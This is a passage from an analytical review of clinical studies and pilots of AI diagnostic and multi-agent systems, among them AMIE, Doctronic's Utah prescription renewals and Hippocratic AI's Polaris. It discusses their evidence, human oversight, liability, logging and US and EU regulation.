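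### Text chat, scripted patients and long answers

Doctors are more used to taking a history in person, by telephone or by video than by typing. Tu and colleagues defend their use of text chat by noting that most people use language models this way and that their doctors had two practice sessions. They concede that the doctors might have done better with proper training, and that the lack of voice and facial expression may have put them at an unfair disadvantage.

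AMIE diagnosed as accurately from the doctors' transcripts as from its own interviews. The doctors had gathered enough information by text for it to do so, which means awkward typing probably doesn't explain much of the difference in diagnosis. The objection is stronger for empathy, because doctors who would have reassured a frightened patient with a look and a pause had to type something instead, while AMIE could produce long replies quickly.

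AMIE's replies were better organised than the doctors' and much longer. Tu and colleagues accept that the length may have raised AMIE's empathy scores, since patients tend to be more satisfied when a doctor spends longer with them. In the g-AMIE study, Vedadi and colleagues found no significant correlation between length and ratings, but they could not rule out an effect on how complete the notes seemed. A trial that gave AMIE a word limit could settle whether length affects the ratings. Length could also have weakened the blinding, because an actor who receives three tidy paragraphs in a few seconds may well guess that an AI wrote them.

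This problem affects diagnostic accuracy less, since a long explanation doesn't make a wrong first diagnosis right. The ratings for empathy and explanation quality are much weaker evidence that AMIE communicates better than a doctor would in a clinic.

Palepu and colleagues acknowledge that scripted patients are not representative of clinical care. The scenarios have definite answers and stay close to the main complaint, whereas a real follow-up visit may turn out to be about something else. Some things were also easier for the doctors, because visits set weeks apart in the story took place only a day or two apart, and the doctors could reread the earlier conversations.

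The doctors' performance matters as much as the realism of the patients. One referee read two sample cases and found the doctor in one of them "highly questionable". The doctor had jumped to a conclusion about rheumatoid arthritis without asking further questions, and colleagues who saw the transcript shared the referee's concern. The doctor in the other case behaved much more normally. Two cases out of 100 cannot show how common the problem was, but a doctor typing to an actor has less reason to be thorough than one treating a real patient. The same referee tried AMIE and found that it was slow and asked many questions with little sense of direction, like a medical student. Palepu and colleagues later agreed to release all the scenarios along with AMIE's responses.

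## Use with real patients

Real patients don't follow a case written in advance, and they may want to discuss a different problem from the one on the booking form. This happened twice when Google tried AMIE with patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. One patient's concern turned out to involve pregnancy and another's mental health, both topics the study had excluded.

Few studies have gone this far. The table shows the division of work in the main systems that have reached patients or soon will.

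| System | What the agents do | What people do | Who can stop or override it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMIE in Boston | One agent takes the history and suggests diagnoses | One doctor watches the chat, and another clinician treats the patient | The watching doctor, the patient |
| Doctronic consultations | More than 100 agents take the history and draft notes and a plan | A clinician sees the patient by video | The clinician |
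| Doctronic renewals in Utah | Several agents check a prescription and decide whether to renew it | Doctors review all the decisions at first, then a sample | The patient, pharmacist, reviewing doctor, company or state |
| Polaris phone calls | One agent talks while more than 30 others check | Staff take the calls that the system hands over | The patient, or an agent that transfers the call |
| MAI-DxO in Boston (planned) | One model plays five roles | The usual clinicians provide the care | The usual clinicians |

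### AMIE in a Boston clinic

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of AMIE, and Google's parent company funded the study. The version of AMIE used is a single agent running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, with different instructions for each of five phases, from opening questions to a final summary. The study is therefore evidence about AI interviews with patients but not about teams of agents.

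The clinic scheduled 1,452 urgent care visits between April and November 2025. Of the 114 patients who began a chat with AMIE, 100 finished it and 98 then saw a clinician, up to five days later. Participants had to be adults who spoke English as their main language, had a single complaint and could use a computer rather than just a phone. Clinic staff had already ruled out emergencies. More than half of the clinic's urgent care visits were by people over 60, but only 39% of participants gave their age as 50 or older.

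A doctor watched each chat live through a video call, with the camera off. The doctor had to stop the chat if the patient seemed likely to harm someone, became very distressed by the AI, faced a risk of clinical harm or asked to stop. None of the 100 chats met these criteria, but doctors spoke up in three. One corrected AMIE, which had mistaken a past operation for an upcoming one, another explained when to seek emergency care, and a third asked about symptoms to rule out an emergency.

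Zero stops in 100 chats is compatible with a true stop rate of up to about 3%. It also can't show whether AMIE would recognise an emergency, because no participant needed to go to an emergency department.

Eight weeks after each visit, three doctors read the patient's chart and settled on a final diagnosis. AMIE's list of up to seven diagnoses included it in 88 of 98 cases (90%), and the first diagnosis on the list matched it in 55 (56%). These figures may overstate AMIE's accuracy, because the treating clinicians received its list before the visit and could have written one of its suggestions in the chart. However, AMIE's accuracy was not significantly lower in the 46 cases where a test confirmed the diagnosis, so its influence on the clinicians probably explains only part of the agreement.

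Other doctors compared AMIE's diagnoses and plans with the clinicians'. They found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or in the safety and appropriateness of the plans, but they rated the clinicians' plans as more practical and cost-effective. The clinicians could examine the patient and read the medical record. Most also had AMIE's transcript, so the comparison doesn't show how well the clinicians would have done without AMIE. The blinding was also imperfect. The raters guessed which plan came from AMIE in 84% of cases, and about 70% of those guesses were right.

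Patients' attitudes towards AI improved after the chat and remained more positive than before after the visit. But fewer than half thought that AMIE would keep their information confidential or that it seemed honest and trustworthy. They also rated the conversations lower than actors had in earlier AMIE studies. Brodeur and colleagues suggest that this may reflect a limit of simulated consultations. Actors' ratings may therefore not reliably predict patients' ratings.

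The clinicians returned 60 surveys about individual visits. In 16 of them, they reported that they had not had a chance to read AMIE's notes. In the other 44, they found the notes helpful in 75% of cases and thought the chat had definitely or probably changed what they did in 57%.

### Doctronic's published comparison

Doctronic runs an online service in which patients describe their symptoms to an AI system and can then pay to see a doctor by video. Hayat, Kudrautsau and colleagues (2025), who work for Doctronic, describe the AI system in *Toward the Autonomous AI Doctor* as having more than 100 agents, each with its own clinical role. Their study covers 500 urgent care consultations from March 2025. The system interviewed each patient and wrote a note with at least four possible diagnoses and a plan. A clinician then saw the patient by video and wrote a separate note.

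GPT-4 judged that the system's note and the clinician's gave the same first diagnosis in 81% of cases. It also judged that one of the system's top four diagnoses matched the clinician's first choice in 95.4%, and that the treatment plans were compatible in 99.2%. A doctor reviewed 97 pairs of notes that GPT-4 had not matched. The doctor preferred the system's note in 35 pairs and the clinician's in nine, found no real difference in the diagnosis in 36, and couldn't decide in 17. Counting those 36 as matches would raise agreement on the first diagnosis to about 88%.

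The main flaw is that the clinicians received the system's note before they saw the patient. They didn't have to use it, but a clinician who reads "acute sinusitis" before a visit is more likely to diagnose it. The study therefore measures how often clinicians kept the system's diagnosis rather than how often they would have reached it independently. The doctor who reviewed the disagreements could also recognise the AI's notes by their style.

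Compatible treatment plans are an easy standard to meet. Many urgent care patients have a viral infection that needs rest and fluids, so two different diagnoses can lead to much the same plan. When GPT-4 scored how similarly a clinician would interpret each pair of notes, the average was only 6.1 out of 10.

The study didn't test a single-model version of Doctronic, so it is unclear what the 100 agents contribute. It also didn't follow patients to find out whether they recovered.

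### Prescription renewals in Utah

Doctronic cited these figures when it applied to Utah for permission to use AI to renew prescriptions. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can relax a rule for a limited trial, but according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, the agency that regulates the industry must agree. The terms are in the office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which includes Doctronic's proposal for a "multi-agent AI system".

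The system first confirms the patient's identity and reads a photograph of the pill bottle or label. It then looks for a newer prescription in Surescripts, an electronic prescription network. Next it asks whether the medicine is working and about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent illness. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, it sends the renewal to a pharmacy. It is not allowed to start a new medicine, change a treatment plan or handle controlled substances. Complex cases and those with conflicting information go to a doctor, and the patient or pharmacist can ask for a doctor at any time.

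In October 2026, Utah approved a similar arrangement for Nolla Health, whose AI prescribes topical treatments for acne. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of review similar to Doctronic's.

| Stage | Doctronic | Nolla |
|---|---|---|
| A doctor approves each decision before it takes effect | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
| A doctor reviews each decision afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Up to the 500th patient |
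| A doctor reviews a sample | 5–10% each month | A weekly sample |

The main terms of the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's agreement with Nolla (*Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026) refer to the product only as "AI technology", so they don't show whether it has more than one agent. Nolla is more useful here as an example of releasing control in stages. By 9 October, Utah also had pilots with Legion and August AI, according to Bruce's *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (2026).

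Staged release limits the damage from an early failure, but the stages include few patients for the number of drugs covered. Doctronic's list has 192 medicines, so 250 patients is little more than one per medicine. If doctors found no serious error in those 250 patients, the true rate of serious errors could still be up to about 1.2%. If they found none in 1,250 patients, it could be up to 0.24%. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a law firm's summary, describes the first stage as 250 renewals for each class of drug. That would be a much stronger test, but the agreement defines the stage by number of patients.

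In the last stage, at least 90% of renewals get no routine review by a doctor. The state also judges the system partly by how often doctors agree with it, but agreement would be high even if doctors approved every renewal without reading it. Adding a few deliberately unsafe renewals to the review queue would show whether doctors were catching errors.

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objected to the pilot in a letter of 20 April, signed by 11 of its 14 members. The letter called for an immediate suspension and complained that the board had learned of the agreement only after it was made. The next day, the Utah Department of Commerce refused in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) because the pilot was still in its first stage, with a doctor approving every renewal. The department added that the system would have to show consistent safety before the pilot moved to the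 next stage.

The agents may also lack information they need. The list includes apixaban, a blood thinner whose safe dose depends partly on how well the kidneys work. A patient may remember having a kidney test but not the result. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026) examined whether the pilot should require access to the patient's existing health record. Adding more agents would not solve this problem if none of them had the test result.

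### Polaris and the agents that listen in

Hippocratic AI's Polaris talks to patients by phone about matters such as appointments, test results and preparation for procedures. *Polaris* (2024) introduced its design, in which a primary agent holds the conversation and specialist agents supply information for particular tasks. The current version, Polaris 4, has more than 30 of these supporting models, according to *Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (Mukherjee, Sanz Ausin and colleagues, 2026). Some check medicines, overdoses or laboratory values, and others decide whether a human should take over. Verifiers check statements about insurance policies against the source and confirm that an appointment the agent has promised is in the clinic's calendar.

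The company's safety evidence comes from two kinds of call. In test calls, nurses and doctors act as patients and flag errors. In one series of 306,965 interactions with 6,527 clinicians, the share of correct advice rose from about 80% to 99.58% over four versions of the system. These callers knew which mistakes to look for, but they were not ill and did not depend on the advice.

The second kind is **calls with real patients**. Mukherjee and colleagues compared the full system with the main model alone. Theirs is the only evaluation here that compares a team with a single model on patients' conversations.

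| Error rate (%) | Main model alone | Full system |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory values and vital signs | 1.5 | 0.01 |
| Medicines | 3.1 | 0.01 |
| Handing over to a human | 7.4 | 0.07 |
| Booking appointments | 13.7 | 0.1 |
| Completing forms | 15.0 | 0.5 |

The gain in booking appointments is the easiest to believe, because the verifier can look up the appointment. In earlier experiments, agents that checked work against something definite also did better. The 300-fold drop in medication errors is far larger than the effect of using several agents in any of those experiments, and nobody outside the company has reproduced it. Since patients presumably spoke only to the full system, the figures for the main model alone must come from a reconstruction, such as replaying recorded calls.

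Both versions had the same 7.3% error rate in recognising medical speech. The specialists work from the same transcript as the main model, so one misheard drug name can mislead them all unless the system asks the patient to repeat it.

Mukherjee and colleagues rate 99.9% of connected calls as free of clinical error and the errors in the rest as harmless. At that rate, about 10,000 of every 10 million calls would contain an error. Reviewers can judge what the agent said, but they would have to follow up with the patients to learn whether anyone was harmed.

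The share of calls that needed a human fell from 3.4% in June 2025 to 0.77% in August. The reported rate of handover errors also fell, from 0.32% to 0.07%, which suggests that the system had stopped making unnecessary transfers rather than started missing real problems.

At WellSpan Health, a group of hospitals and clinics in Pennsylvania and Maryland, the system held nearly two million conversations in 13 months. One project coached people preparing for a colonoscopy. Of the 1,627 people it contacted, 30.8% completed a full conversation and 460 (28%) gave ratings, which averaged 8.65 out of 10. The ratings probably leave out people who hung up early. The project measured completed calls and satisfaction but didn't measure whether patients arrived properly prepared.

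Brodeur and colleagues describe Hippocratic AI's agents as limited to low-risk, non-diagnostic tasks. A good record with mammogram reminders is weak evidence that the same design could safely assess chest pain.

### The planned study of MAI-DxO

In Microsoft's planned study at a Boston hospital, patients will use MAI-DxO in addition to their usual care. This protects them if the system is wrong and lets researchers compare two assessments of the same person. The study would also be the first test of MAI-DxO's panel on people who can forget, misunderstand or leave things out.

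Under this design, if MAI-DxO requests a scan that the usual clinicians don't order, there will be no result to give it. SDBench avoided this problem because its gatekeeper could invent missing results. With real patients, the researchers would have to order extra tests, with their costs and risks, or judge the panel on incomplete evidence.

Researchers testing MAI-DxO with real patients must also decide whether the clinicians see its conclusions. If they do, their diagnoses are no longer independent of the system's, as in the Doctronic study. If they don't, the study can compare accuracy but can't show whether MAI-DxO improves patients' health. Running the underlying model alone on the same patients would show whether the five roles improve its results outside the benchmark.

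### Who answers for a shared decision

Suppose a man asks Doctronic to renew his apixaban and mentions that his stools have turned black, a possible sign of internal bleeding. One agent summarises this as "mild stomach upset". A second finds no conflict with his other medicines, a third approves the renewal, and a doctor who reads only the summary signs it. The first agent made the mistake, but it can't lose a licence or pay damages, so responsibility has to fall on the company, the doctor or both.

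Utah's agreement makes Doctronic fully responsible for monitoring and operating the system, and requires the company to protect the state from any claims. An injured patient can still sue the company. The state's licensing division agrees not to discipline a clinician who is only the named prescriber on a renewal, provided the clinician relied on the system and had no direct contact with the patient. This is fair to a clinician who never saw the case, but it means that the prescriber named on a prescription may have made no decision about it.

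The AMIE study divided responsibility more clearly. One doctor could stop the chat, while another clinician examined the patient and chose the treatment. AMIE's suggestions still seem to have affected many visits, so a record of the clinician's final decision would not show how the clinician reached it.

Supervising doctors also need time and access to the original information. As with guardrailed AMIE's notes, a doctor could catch the apixaban error only by reading the patient's own words. If a health system assigns one doctor 200 summaries an hour, that doctor is responsible for supervision but cannot realistically do it.

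### Logs that can trace an error

If the log contains only the final decision, the apixaban renewal looks like a doctor's mistake. To find the cause, an investigator would need:

- the patient's exact words and any photographs or test results
- each agent's instructions, the information it received and its output
- the version of each model and the time of each step
- replies that a checking agent blocked or rewrote
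- what the doctor saw, how long it was open, and any changes

The investigator could then correct the summary and rerun the later agents. If those agents now refuse the renewal, the summary was probably the cause. If they still approve it, the system has a second fault. The test needs several runs, as in the experiments with planted errors.

Developers change models, so tracing an error to the right one requires a record of which version was in use. The AMIE study, for example, switched from Gemini 2.5 Pro to the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash after 50 patients. Brodeur and colleagues also found that AMIE's confidence in its diagnoses was unrelated to their accuracy. A system that called a doctor only when its confidence was low would therefore miss many of its errors.

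In its proposal, Doctronic promises to log every decision point, and a language model reviews every conversation. But the agreement exempts the system from telehealth providers' usual duty to keep medical records and make them available to each patient. Someone harmed by a renewal might have to obtain the evidence through the company, the state or a court.

### Rules in the United States and the European Union

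State and federal laws technically do not allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, as the Associated Press reported in *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). Utah waived the requirements for its pilot, and the US Food and Drug Administration signalled that it did not plan to intervene.

American law treats software intended to diagnose or treat disease as a medical device. Congress exempted some software that advises health professionals, provided they can review the basis for the advice themselves. The exemption does not cover software that advises patients directly. The same panel of agents could therefore fall under different rules depending on whether a doctor or a patient reads its answer.

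In the European Union, software that informs diagnosis or treatment generally counts as a medical device and usually needs an assessment by an outside body. The EU's AI Act adds duties for most such devices, including automatic logs, risk management, and oversight by people who can override or stop the system. Organisations that use these systems must keep any logs they control for at least six months. As of December 2026, these duties are not yet binding on medical devices. The original timetable applied them from August 2027, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay of up to a year.

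Both sets of rules apply to the product as a whole. A company can't satisfy them by showing that each of its 30 agents works well alone, because errors may arise when one agent passes information to another.

### The trials still to be done

None of the patient studies here randomly assigned people to the AI system or to ordinary care. The AMIE study had no comparison group, and the Doctronic study retrospectively compared two notes about the same patient. WellSpan's call centres covered twice as many practices after adopting Polaris, but other changes over the 13-month period could have contributed. A control group matters because patients may make poor decisions even when the AI gives good answers, as Bean and colleagues' randomised study of simulated illness showed.

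A more informative trial would assign patients at random to usual care, to one model with a good checklist, or to a team of agents using the same model. Both AI systems would have the same access to medical records and the same supervision. Researchers would count correct diagnoses, unnecessary tests, return visits and hospital admissions over the following months. Comparing the AI groups with usual care would show whether AI helps, and comparing them with each other would show whether the team is worth its extra cost.

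Even that trial would probably miss rare harms. If serious harm affected one patient in 1,000 under usual care and two in 1,000 with the AI, a trial would need about 23,500 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The 98 patients in the AMIE analysis and the 500 consultations in Doctronic's study are far too few. Polaris's millions of calls would be enough only if somebody recorded what happened to the patients afterwards.
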